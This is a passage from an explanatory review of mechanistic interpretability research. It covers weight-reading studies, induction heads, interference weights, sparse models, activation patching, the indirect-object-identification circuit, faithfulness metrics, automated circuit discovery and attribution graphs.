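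The readings also involve simplifications. The curve neurons receive their input through a narrow intermediate layer, and the published grids multiply the weights on either side of it together, which ignores a ReLU in between. More importantly, each neuron has many smaller weights that nobody explained. Treating them as noise is reasonable if they mostly cancel, but they can add up. Suppose a neuron has one weight of 1 and two hundred weights of 0.02. If every input is 1, the large weight contributes 1 and the small ones together contribute 4. A photograph activates many more neurons than a drawn curve on a plain background, so tests with drawings probably understate the effect of the small weights. The handwritten neurons' trouble with colour and texture is consistent with this.

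Small weights could also carry a whole feature. Using sparse autoencoders, Gorton later found evidence that module 3b spreads some curve orientations over several neurons. Keeping only the largest weight into each neuron would probably miss such a circuit.

### Attention as two tables

Attention heads have no counterpart in InceptionV1. Elhage and colleagues studied small models that had only attention layers, and found a way to turn one such layer into tables that people can read.

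Where a head attends depends on a score for each pair of positions:

score(i, j) = xᵢᵀ W_QK xⱼ

Here xᵢ is the residual stream at the current (destination) token, and xⱼ is the stream at an earlier (source) token. W_QK is the product of the head's query and key matrices. A softmax turns the scores into shares of attention. A separate matrix, which Elhage and colleagues call W_OV, determines what the head copies.

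In a one-layer model without MLPs, each attention head reads only token vectors and position information. Elhage and colleagues could therefore multiply each head's matrices by the ones that convert tokens to vectors and vectors to output scores. This gives a QK table, which lists how strongly each destination token attends to each source token, and an OV table, which lists how much each source token raises or lowers the score of every possible next token. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each table has 2.5 billion entries.

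Together the tables describe what Elhage and colleagues call skip-trigrams, patterns of the form "A … B C", where the head attends from B back to A and makes C more likely. Most of the large entries concerned copying, in which a token that has already appeared becomes more likely to appear again where it would plausibly fit. The researchers looked for copying automatically using the eigenvalues of the OV tables, since a positive eigenvalue means that some combination of tokens raises its own scores. By that measure, 10 of the 12 heads in one model were mainly copying heads. Positive eigenvalues don't guarantee copying, but the researchers' inspection of the tables agreed with the count.

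The tables also explain a type of error. Suppose a head has learned "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". When "keep" appears earlier in the text, the head's effect on the next token is

effect = (attention from "in" or "at" to "keep") × (effect of "keep" on "mind" or "bay")

If both attention shares are 0.5 and both effects are 4, the head adds 2 to "mind" after "in" and 2 to "bay" after "at", as it should. But it also adds 2 to "bay" after "in" and 2 to "mind" after "at". To avoid "keep in bay", the head would have to stop attending from "in" to "keep", which would lose "keep in mind", or stop "keep" from raising "bay", which would lose "keep at bay". Two heads could each handle one phrase, but a model has a limited number of heads. Elhage and colleagues often found such errors in the tables. Their analysis is a good early example of explaining a model's mistakes from its weights, although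 they didn't measure how much the errors worsened its predictions.

The softmax complicates the analysis by making source tokens compete, so the attention that "keep" receives depends on everything else in the text. The tables are also very large, and Elhage and colleagues compared their understanding to that of someone who knows how to query a large database but can't hold its contents in their head.

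### Induction heads

With two layers, one head can use another's output. Elhage and colleagues found that small two-layer models used this mainly for one purpose, to continue sequences that have already appeared in the text. They called the heads responsible induction heads. Suppose the text is "Mr Dursley was proud. Mr" and each word is one token:

1. A head in the first layer attends from each token to the one before it. At "Dursley", it writes to the stream that the previous token was "Mr".
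2. At the second "Mr", a head in the second layer looks for positions whose previous token was "Mr". It finds "Dursley" and attends to it.
3. The second head's OV matrix copies what it attends to, so "Dursley" becomes more likely as the next token.

A one-layer model can make "Dursley" more likely only because the word has appeared earlier in the text and often follows words like "Mr". The two-layer version uses what followed the current word the last time it appeared, so it should also work on sequences the model has never seen. Elhage and colleagues tested this with random tokens repeated three times, where ordinary language statistics don't help, and the heads still attended to the right places.

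The weights can be used for a second test of this account. If it is correct, the QK matrix, traced back through the first-layer head, should match identical tokens, and the OV matrix should copy. Both should then have mostly positive eigenvalues, and they did for every induction head. The researchers had selected these heads partly because they read a lot from the first-layer head, but that didn't guarantee the result, since a strong connection needn't be positive.

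This is stronger evidence than attention patterns alone would provide. However, Elhage and colleagues checked the weights only after forming a hypothesis from which tokens the heads attended to. They confirmed it for small models without MLP layers, although they reported seeing similar heads in large ones.

### The modular addition network

MLP layers make reading weights much harder, because their nonlinear function prevents researchers from considering each input separately. If a ReLU neuron has a weight of 2 on one input and −3 on another, the first weight has no effect when both inputs are 1, since the sum is −1 and the neuron outputs 0. Researchers can expand a one-layer attention-only model into separate paths from input to output and add them up, but the contribution of a path through an MLP neuron depends on the neuron's other inputs.

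Neel Nanda and four colleagues nevertheless worked out the algorithm of a transformer with an MLP layer in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). The model had one layer, and its only task was to add two numbers modulo 113, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. This is like adding hours on a clock with 113 hours. The algorithm they found uses a few frequencies k, and for each one sets w = 2πk/113:

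1. The model represents the inputs a and b by cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb), which places each number on a circle.
2. It combines these using standard trigonometric identities, such as cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb).
3. For each possible answer c, it computes a score proportional to cos(w(a + b − c)), which is largest when c is the correct answer.

One frequency isn't enough to separate the right answer reliably from the wrong ones. At k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores cos(2π × 112/113), or 0.998, almost as much as the right answer's 1. At k = 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.99. The network used five frequencies, which together give the right answer a much higher score than the others.

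The researchers found the first and last steps in the weights. They decomposed the embedding matrix, which turns numbers into vectors, into waves of different frequencies and found that only a few were prominent. The matrix from the MLP neurons to the output contained the same ones. For the middle step they relied on activations, which showed that most neurons responded to the products of sines and cosines that the trigonometric identities require. Removing any one of the five key frequencies hurt performance, while removing others did not.

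This is one of the most complete accounts of a transformer's algorithm, but the task made the algorithm much easier to find. Modular addition has a known mathematical structure, and the model did nothing else. A researcher who suspected periodic functions knew exactly what to look for. Researchers rarely have such a precise hypothesis about something a large language model does, and the neurons involved also have many other uses.

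### Interference weights

Superposition makes weights hard to read even if researchers know every feature. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues described implicit connections between any two layers of a transformer, which they called virtual weights. These are the product of the matrix with which the earlier layer writes to the residual stream and the matrix with which the later layer reads from it. If the stream stores more features than it has dimensions, some of these virtual weights connect unrelated features.

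Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call these interference weights. They reinterpret the toy model of superposition as a very simple circuit that should copy each feature to itself. When five features form a pentagon in two dimensions, for example, each feature has a virtual weight of 1.45 to itself, 0.45 to each of its two neighbours and −1.17 to each of the other two. Only the five weights from a feature to itself belong to the circuit. The other 20 exist because the features share two dimensions, and some are almost as large in magnitude as those five.

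In a preliminary note, researchers tested whether interference weights could be told apart from real ones. They trained two models with different random seeds to copy 100 features stored in 20 dimensions. The real weights were positive in both models, but the interference weights in one did not predict those in the other. They then replaced the copying task with a random circuit of 128 features in 16 dimensions. The real and interference weights overlapped in size, so dropping the small weights would remove part of the real circuit. The researchers asked readers to treat the note with low confidence. They suspected that interference weights might determine whether anyone can understand a model's weights as a whole, rather than its behaviour on one input at a time.

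Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, looked for interference weights in a real one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. They replaced its MLP neurons with a transcoder of 4,096 latents, then calculated every virtual weight between tokens, positions, latents and outputs. There were about 331 million, more than a hundred times the number of parameters in the model.

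The model can complete the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", whose last two tokens are "IN" and "E". The largest virtual weight directly from "IN" to the output favours "utions" as the next token. But "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data, so any effect this weight has makes the prediction worse. Someone reading the weights from largest to smallest would start with this harmful connection.

Turner and colleagues sorted the weights by effectiveness, which estimates how much removing a weight changes the model's predictions, and by helpfulness, which is how much removing it increases the loss. The "utions" weight was about a thousandth as effective as the best weights from "IN". When they sorted by effectiveness, the top continuations for "IN" were sensible upper-case ones, with "T" first and "E" second. Large weights weren't always misleading, however. For a latent that responds to Chinese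 text, the largest weights already pointed to Chinese characters.

Another latent, which responds to newlines in code, shows how an accurate weight can mislead. Its largest positive weights are for positions in the text, and its weight for newline is only weakly positive. But the latent also receives position information through attention, which almost cancels the contribution of the position weights. The latent instead relies on attention to detect the right kind of code, and on strong negative weights for other whitespace tokens to avoid activating on spaces and tabs.

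Removing the 70% of virtual weights with the lowest effectiveness raised the loss by only about 0.01, compared with a final training loss of about 3.3. Removing the smallest weights raised it much more. This supports the suspicion that size is a poor guide to which weights are noise, at least in this model. But far too many weights remained. In a random sample of 7,765, about 48% lowered the loss on average. Turner and colleagues estimated that keeping 90% of the total benefit would take 2.4% of the weights, but that is still about 8 million, nearly three times the size of the original model. They concluded that better filtering wouldn't be enough and that researchers need to describe the model in terms of different units.

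### Training models with few weights

Researchers could also train models that have few weights to read. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, did this at OpenAI with models trained on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest entries of each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron could then read from and write to only a few places, which made it harder to spread a concept over many neurons.

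"Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits" (Gao et al., 2025) tested sparse models on 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether a string should end with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, the network was searched for the smallest part that could still do the task when everything else was fixed at its average activation. These circuits had about a sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary dense models with the same overall loss. Deleting the circuit and keeping the rest of the network badly damaged performance on the task.

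The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. An early MLP layer has one neuron that is active on any opening quotation mark and another that is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to decide which type to copy. This matches the split between the QK matrix, which determines where a head attends, and the OV matrix, which determines what it copies. The four main components have 41 connections to the network in total, including the 9 in the circuit, so a person might be able to find the circuit without knowing the task.

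Gao and colleagues put a circuit for closing lists to a more demanding test by using it to predict the model's mistakes. The model has to close a nested list with two brackets and a flat list with one. They found that one attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far, and that a later head outputs two brackets if the average is high enough. If this is right, a long list should dilute the signal, and the model should close a long nested list with only one bracket. Two opening brackets give an average of 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.02 over 100. The model did fail on long nested lists, and an unmatched bracket in a comment could make it close a flat list with two brackets. The failure on long lists also occurred in dense models of similar ability, which nobody had designed to be readable.

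This is the kind of test Olah and colleagues asked for in 2020, a prediction from the weights that could have turned out false. But Gao and colleagues studied only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day. The six main channels in the nested-list circuit had 283 connections to the rest of the network, and other components left out of the description had another 1,217. Gao and colleagues thought it would be hard to trace that circuit without already knowing the task. Some nodes also had other meanings outside the tasks.

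*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tested explanations of individual weights in one of OpenAI's sparse models, in a sparse and a dense model trained on simple stories, and in the dense model Pythia-70M. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in the sparse models had an explanation that passed the test, a far larger fraction than in the dense models. The paper also counts zeros as trivially interpretable, which greatly raises the overall share when almost every weight is zero, so the share among nonzero weights is more informative.

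Small circuits may also misrepresent the model. Turner and colleagues describe a replication by Drori, who found that circuits in weight-sparse models could be small and readable without being faithful to what the model computes. Fixing a component at its average can hide that the full model uses it.

Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters. They don't expect such models ever to match the most capable ones, so they trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with learned "bridges" that translate activations between the two at every layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to output the other type.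 The same method worked less well on a second task. Gao and colleagues called these results preliminary, but bridges are probably the most plausible way for sparse models to help explain models that people use.

### Splitting the weights into parts

Parameter decomposition tries to split the weights of an ordinary trained network, rather than its activations, into meaningful parts. Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD), which Braun and colleagues introduced in 2025, writes all of a network's weights as a sum of components. Each component should be simple, and as few as possible should be needed for any one input.

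In the pentagon example, the weights form a matrix with two rows and five columns, one column per feature. That matrix is the sum of five components, each a matrix that keeps one column and has zeros elsewhere. If only feature 3 is active, the network needs only the third component, so this split meets all three requirements. A method that looked at the two dimensions separately would find both involved in every feature.

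The first tests of APD used toy networks like this one, for which researchers knew the right answer. A successor from the same year, Stochastic Parameter Decomposition (SPD), uses simpler components, each of which reads a single direction and writes a single direction. It finds which components matter for an input by removing random amounts of the others and checking whether the output changes. These changes made SPD more stable and easier to scale than APD, and according to Turner and colleagues, later work has extended it to small transformers, including GPT-2. Researchers have applied sparse autoencoders to much larger models, with billions of parameters.

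Olah, Turner and Conerly doubt one of the method's assumptions, that each mechanism adds its own share to the weights. Suppose a network has to double two features that never occur together, and stores the first as positive values and the second as negative values along one dimension. A weight of 2 doubles both, but if each mechanism added its own 2, the weight would be 4. One could call the shared weight a single mechanism for doubling, but they think that description becomes less natural when features overlap only partly and share only some of their weights.

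Interference would also remain a problem, because components in different layers still communicate through the residual stream. Turner and colleagues point out that multiplying these components together gives virtual weights with the same kinds of interference.

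## What does changing activations show about a circuit?

Researchers have read whole algorithms from weights only in small or specially trained networks. For ordinary language models, they mostly rely on experiments in which they change an activation while the model is running and see what happens to the output.

The meaning of "circuit" changed along with the method. In 2020 a circuit consisted of features and the weights between them, and the account of the curve circuit was meant to hold for any image. In language-model research, a circuit is usually a set of components, such as attention heads, that accounts for the model's behaviour on one task, tested with one kind of prompt. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) acknowledged that their definition was coarser than Olah and colleagues' because its nodes are model components rather than features. Coarser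 circuits are much easier to find in large models. But a head can belong to one even if nobody knows what features it uses, and the circuit may not account for the model's behaviour on other prompts.

### Activation patching

Activation patching can help find where a model represents which landmark a sentence is about. *PatchLens* (2026) uses the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in", which the model completes with "Paris", and "The Colosseum is in", which it completes with "Rome". Researchers save the activations from the first prompt, then run the second and replace one activation with the corresponding saved one. If the output moves towards "Paris", that activation carries information that distinguishes the two prompts. The prompt that produces the behaviour of interest is called the clean prompt, and the other is called the corrupted prompt.

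A common measure is the logit difference, which here is the model's score for "Paris" minus its score for "Rome". Researchers often normalize it:

effect = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

For example, if the logit difference is 3 on the clean prompt, −1 on the corrupted prompt and 1 after patching, the effect is (1 + 1) / (3 + 1) = 0.5, so the patch restored half of the gap between the two prompts. An effect of 0 means the patch left the logit difference unchanged, and 1 means it fully restored the clean value.

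An effect of 0.5 doesn't mean the component accounts for half of the behavior. Researchers can also patch in the other direction, inserting a corrupted activation into the clean run, and the two directions can give different results. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call this second direction noising and the first denoising. Suppose two heads feed the output, and the logit difference is 3 when the model gets the signal it needs and −1 when it doesn't. The table shows the result of patching only one head.

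| Patch to one head | If either head is enough (OR) | If both heads are necessary (AND) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Corrupted activation into the clean run | 3 | −1 |
| Clean activation into the corrupted run | 3 | −1 |

If either of two heads is enough to produce a behaviour, inserting a corrupted activation into one of them (noising) changes nothing, because the other still supplies the signal, so both heads look useless. Inserting a clean activation into either one (denoising) restores the behaviour completely, so each head seems fully responsible, and the two effects add up to 2, where 1 is full restoration. If both heads are necessary, noising finds both and denoising finds neither.

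Heimersheim and Nanda give another reason for using both directions. In their made-up example, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". One head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron turns the combination into "Prize". Inserting the neuron's clean activation restores the answer, because that activation already reflects what the head copied. Inserting the head's clean activation does not restore it, because "Peace" is still missing. Someone who only inserted clean activations would therefore find the neuron and miss the head.

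Patching also misses components that do the same thing for both prompts. With the prompts "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of", it can find where the model represents the person, but not the parts that determine that the answer should be a country.

### Finding the other name

Wang and colleagues at Redwood Research used these methods on GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should predict "Mary". They called this task indirect object identification (IOI) and made prompts by filling 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Over 100,000 prompts, the model gave the correct name a higher logit than the other name 99.3% of the time, and the average difference was 3.56.

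For comparison, they filled the same templates with three unrelated names, so that there was no correct answer. They could then knock out a head by replacing its output with its average output over those prompts. This removes information about which name to predict but keeps whatever the prompts have in common, such as the fact that a name should come next.

They started at the output and worked backwards. To find which heads affected a given component, they changed what each earlier head sent to it and left that head's connections to other heads alone. They called this technique path patching. The resulting circuit has 26 heads in seven classes.

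| Class | Role in the example |
| --- | --- |
| Previous token heads | Copy information about the first "John" to the word after it |
| Duplicate token heads | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal that the name is a repeat |
| Induction heads | Give the same signal by attending to the word after the first "John" |
| S-inhibition heads | At the end of the prompt, attend to the second "John" and turn the name movers away from "John" |
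| Name mover heads | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover heads | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads | Copy the name if the name movers are knocked out |

Together, the heads identify the names, rule out the one that appears twice and output the other. There is good evidence that the three name movers copy names. On average, they gave 59% of their attention to the correct name. The researchers also used the heads' weights to calculate what each would output if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the top five outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

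The S-inhibition heads pass on both the repeated name and the position of its first occurrence, and the position has the larger effect. Elhage and colleagues had found that induction heads continue repeated sequences. Here those heads help supply the position, though Wang and colleagues didn't work out how.

The researchers also used the circuit to predict mistakes. If the model relies on detecting the repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. They added a sentence about Mary between the two clauses, and the share of prompts on which the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. When the extra sentence was about John instead, the share was 0.4%. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that somebody could have found this weakness without the circuit, but the experiment confirmed a prediction that could have been wrong.

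### How much the 26 heads explain

When Wang and colleagues knocked out every head outside the 26-head circuit, the logit difference stayed within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56, which they reported as 87% faithfulness. The 87% can't be credited to the 26 heads alone, because the researchers left all the MLP layers in place. When they knocked out every MLP layer after the first, the model couldn't do the task.

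A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads was about equally faithful, so faithfulness can't show whether a circuit is complete. To test completeness, Wang and colleagues removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and checked whether both got worse by the same amount. Both did for random sets of heads and for whole classes of heads. But a search for the worst cases found sets whose removal left a gap of up to 3.09 between the circuit and the model, almost as large as the model's original logit difference. The full model must have other ways of doing the task that the circuit doesn't include.

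For example, when the researchers knocked out all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because backup heads took over. Someone relying on this test might have concluded that the name movers hardly mattered.

Researchers call this self-repair, or the Hydra effect. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated single heads in models of various families and sizes, and found self-repair on ordinary training text as well as on narrow tasks. The repair was usually partial and varied a lot between prompts, sometimes overshooting the original effect. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a figure of about 0.7 from *The Hydra Effect* (2023). At that rate, if a component adds 1 to the correct answer's score, later components restore 0.7 when it is ablated, and the score falls by only 0.3. The component's effect is still detectable, but the component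 looks less than a third as important as it is.

Wang and colleagues suspected that self-repair comes from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network. Rushing and Nanda found a cause that doesn't depend on dropout, the final LayerNorm, which divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. If removing a head shrinks that size from 10 to 9, everything left in the stream ends up about 11% larger after the division. Rushing and Nanda also found small sets of neurons that compensate for a missing head.

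An output can also stay the same after an ablation because of erasure, in which a later component cancels whatever an earlier one writes. *The Hydra Effect* contrasts erasure with self-repair. Suppose a head adds 2 to a score and a later layer subtracts 2, leaving 0. If we remove the head, the later layer has nothing to cancel, and the total is still 0. In self-repair, the total stays at 2 because the later layer adds 2 only when the head is missing. Removing the head leaves the total unchanged in both cases, so researchers have to look at what the later layer does to tell them apart.

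### Why the score depends on the test

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, retested the IOI circuit with other reasonable methods. Some gave scores above 100%, meaning the circuit favored the correct name more strongly than the full model did, and others gave scores below 0%, meaning it favored the wrong name. They also compared the methods of seven earlier circuit papers and found that no two were the same.

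Wang and colleagues had knocked out whole heads at particular token positions by replacing their activations with averages. Cutting individual connections instead of whole heads raised the score substantially. Using activations from a single corrupted prompt instead of an average lowered it, and so did ablating at every token position. Miller and colleagues were most concerned by the test that cut connections at the positions named in the circuit. This test best matches what Wang and colleagues claimed, and its median score was well over 100%.

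A circuit's score also depends on whether we average over prompts before or after dividing. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 2 and 2. Averaging first gives 2 / 2.5, or 80%. Dividing first gives 50% and 200%, which average 125%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and Miller and colleagues got much higher scores for the IOI circuit by dividing first. Scores also varied widely between prompts, and a few reached tens of thousands of percent. The circuit therefore matches the model well on average but badly on many individual prompts.

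The choice of ablation can also change what the test measures. Miller and colleagues retested a circuit that recalls whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. Replacing the whole model's activations with averages reduced accuracy to chance, about a third. Replacing them with activations from a prompt about someone who plays a different sport reduced it to 0%, because those activations favor a wrong answer.

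Miller and colleagues concluded that the ablation partly defines the task. Someone who wants to know how GPT-2 works out that a name should come next should replace activations with zeros, because averages preserve the information that a name is due. Someone who only wants to know how the model chooses between the two names should use averages. This is a good answer to which method is correct, but it doesn't explain all the variation in scores. Some of it comes from the order of the arithmetic, for example, which has nothing to do with what the model does. A score of 87% is therefore hard to interpret unless the researchers also report how they calculated it and how it varies between prompts.

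### Automating the search

Finding the IOI circuit by hand took a lot of work. GPT-2 small has 144 heads and 12 MLP layers, which gives more than 11,000 pairs of components in which one could send information to the other. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) introduced an algorithm called ACDC (automated circuit discovery) that tests the connections one at a time:

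1. Treat the components as points in a graph and the connections between them as lines.
2. Start at the output and work back towards the input. For each connection, replace the activation it carries with the one from a corrupted prompt.
3. If the model's predictions change by less than a chosen threshold, delete the connection for good. Otherwise, keep it.

ACDC recovered most of the circuits that people had found by hand, but a person still has to choose the behaviour, the prompts and the threshold, and then work out what the remaining components do. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* is therefore too generous when it credits ACDC with rediscovering complete circuits without human intervention.

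The method also has trouble with redundant heads. If either of two heads is enough, ACDC tests the first head's connection, finds no change and deletes it. The second head is then the only one supplying the signal, so the algorithm keeps it. Which head ends up in the circuit depends on the order of testing, and the result doesn't show that the other head would also have been enough.

Researchers can test circuit-finding algorithms on transformers whose circuits they already know. Tracr makes such transformers by compiling a short program into weights, without training. Miller and colleagues studied a Tracr model that reports what share of the characters so far are "x". One of its connections carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every input. Replacing the activations with zeros destroys this information, so the connection is necessary. Replacing them with activations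 from another input preserves it, so the connection seems unnecessary. ACDC and two rival algorithms had failed to recover the whole circuit when the reference circuit assumed zeros but the algorithms used activations from other inputs. When Miller and colleagues changed the reference circuit to match the algorithms' method, all three recovered it perfectly.

ACDC has to run the model at least once for every connection, which is slow for large models. Attribution patching, which Nanda described in 2023, estimates all the effects at once:

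estimated effect = (clean activation − corrupted activation) × gradient

The gradient is how quickly the output changes as the activation changes, measured on the corrupted run. Researchers only have to run each prompt once and calculate the gradients in one backward pass. But the estimate assumes the output keeps changing at the same rate. Suppose the output is max(0, a − 2), and a is 1 on the corrupted prompt and 5 on the clean one. Patching changes the output from 0 to 3, but the gradient at a = 1 is 0, so the estimated effect is 0. This makes the method better for narrowing down candidates than for confirming them.

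In 2024, Samuel Marks and colleagues used similar estimates to build circuits out of sparse autoencoder latents instead of heads. This brought circuits closer to the 2020 definition, because people could label each node with the text that activated it. The researchers also trained a classifier to predict people's professions from their biographies, using data in which profession and gender went together. A person then used the labels to find the latents about gender among those the classifier relied on, and removing them made the classifier much less dependent on gender. The circuits were also much smaller than neuron circuits, but this advantage disappeared in Arora and colleagues' later comparison.

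### Attribution graphs

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) made circuits for individual prompts. They first trained a replacement for the model's MLP layers, called a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its latents reads the residual stream at one layer and helps to predict the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. They trained transcoders with up to 10 million latents on a small 18-layer model, and with up to 30 million on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku.

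When the researchers replaced the 18-layer model's MLP layers with its largest transcoder, the combined model predicted the same next token as the original on about half of the test prompts. They had left out prompts that the original got wrong or answered with more than 80% confidence, so the test was harder than ordinary text. An error in one layer can also affect every later layer.

To study one prompt, they therefore add the transcoder's errors back in at every layer, so that the output matches the original model's exactly. They also freeze the attention patterns (how much each head attends to each token) and the numbers by which LayerNorm divides, using the values from the original model's run on the prompt. With these fixed, the input to each latent is a sum over the earlier latents, tokens and errors, each contributing its activation times a fixed weight.

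An attribution graph shows these contributions as lines between nodes. Even for short prompts there can be millions of lines, so the researchers prune the graph. Pruning typically removes about nine-tenths of the nodes and reduces the share of the behaviour the graph explains by about 20%. The researchers then group similar latents by hand.

For the sum 36 + 59, the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku showed separate paths for the last digit and the approximate size of the answer, which combined to give 95. The researchers tested this in the original model. When they suppressed the latents for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98, as if adding 9 and 9 in the last column. By the same reasoning, suppressing the latents for a number ending in 9 should give 92, because 6 and 6 make 12, but the model answered 91. The interventions confirmed that the last digit has its own path, but the graph didn't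 predict the exact answers.

Ameisen and colleagues also tested the graphs more systematically. They ranked pairs of latents by how strongly one influenced the other in the graph, and by how much ablating the first changed the second in the original model. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.72. The researchers also made the same changes in the replacement model and the original model. The effects were fairly similar one layer later, but diverged quickly over further layers. Larger transcoders were no better in this respect, and they were worse at predicting the size of the effects.

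Some of these tests are also less demanding than they sound. The researchers usually changed whole groups of latents at once, and they chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect. They also froze the attention patterns during the interventions, so the tests couldn't detect whether a change would have made a head attend elsewhere.

Freezing attention causes the most serious gap in the graphs. Suppose a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt". The graph shows that the model predicts "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier, but not why a head attended to that word. The newer method therefore leaves out the induction heads that Elhage and colleagues had explained through their weights. Similarly, the graph for a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War traced the answer "B" to a latent that marks the correct option, but didn't show how the model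 determined that 1945 was correct.

Anthropic's researchers estimated that the graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples, such as one on naming the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, came from these successes. One failure involved a request for malware that they had disguised with odd spelling and capital letters. Almost all the nodes on those words were errors, so they couldn't trace why the model refused. Graphs also show only active latents, so they can miss suppressed ones that matter. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, latents for familiar people and things suppress latents for being unable to answer. To explain why the model makes up an answer, researchers may have to find out why the latents for being unable to answer stayed off.

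Anthropic's researchers have since worked on the attention problem. They break each attention score down into contributions from pairs of latents, one at the token the head attends from and one at the token it attends to. This is difficult because there are so many pairs. If 200 latents are active at each token, each pair of tokens has 40,000 pairs of latents. Anthropic has also released its circuit-tracing tools as open source. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of models, hosts replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, EleutherAI, Google DeepMind and two other companies.

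### Many circuits for one behaviour

Even a perfect faithfulness score doesn't single out one circuit. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to check every possible circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 different circuits inside it that computed XOR perfectly on their own.

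They then looked for ways to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR. Each circuit had about 536 interpretations on average that fitted its neurons' activations, for a total of 45,543 across all the circuits. Many of these describe different algorithms. For example, a network could compute XOR as "a or b, but not both" or as "a without b, or b without a", which require different intermediate steps.

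Other researchers start instead with an algorithm and look for neurons that might carry out each step. To test a match, they replace those neurons' activations with their values on another input and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Méloux and colleagues tried this on one network with two algorithms for XOR, and both passed perfectly, with 159 different matches between them.

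The problem grew with the size of the network. The median number of explanations that started from a circuit rose from 38 with two neurons in each hidden layer to 910,000 with five. Networks that had to compute several gates at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four gates. A larger network, trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

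These numbers probably exaggerate the problem for language models. XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from the noise the researchers added, so matching its behaviour rules out few explanations. Some of the circuits may also be nearly the same, differing only by a neuron that doesn't affect the answer. The drop with more gates suggests that a network with more to do allows fewer alternative explanations. Méloux and colleagues accept that their networks are very different from language models, but argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears in larger models should show why.

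Sometimes a network really does have several circuits for a task. If either of two heads is enough, each gives a working circuit, and a good explanation should include both. Wang and colleagues designed their completeness test to catch explanations that include only one. Méloux and colleagues similarly suggest stricter tests that require a causal reason for leaving a component out. They doubt that preferring the simplest circuit would be enough, because in their experiments it didn't pick out a single explanation.

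Another reply is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it makes correct predictions and lets people control the model. Méloux and colleagues compare this to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the world differently but predict the same result for every experiment. The comparison only partly fits, because two circuits may make the same predictions on the prompts researchers tested but different ones about the effect of editing a particular neuron. Someone who wants to remove a behaviour from a model needs to know which circuit is right.

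### Benchmarks

In 2025, Aaron Mueller and colleagues released the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which makes results easier to compare because everyone uses the same models, prompts and ablations. The best methods for finding circuits either estimated each component's effect, as attribution patching does, or learned which components to keep. For finding where a model stores a particular variable, sparse autoencoder latents did no better than the ordinary coordinates of the activation vector. A benchmark can show which method does best under one kind of ablation, but researchers still have to decide whether that ablation suits their question.

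The IOI task remains a popular test case. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it to study why GPT-2 small makes mistakes, and reports that the model got 79.7% of prompts right. Wang and colleagues reported a much higher 99.3%, perhaps because they counted an answer as correct whenever the right name scored higher than the other name, even if a third word scored higher than both.

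But its popularity makes it a poor test for AI systems that do interpretability research. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5 describes the circuit's name movers and S-inhibition heads and wrongly credits the published work on them to Anthropic. If a system can recall the circuit from its training data, describing it correctly doesn't show that the system can find circuits.

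## Do different models learn the same features?

Researchers can learn little about other models from a correct account of a circuit in GPT-2 small unless those models contain something similar. The third claim made in 2020 was that different models do learn similar features and circuits. Researchers have to settle this for features first, because they can't check whether two networks connect the same features in the same way until they have found those features in both.

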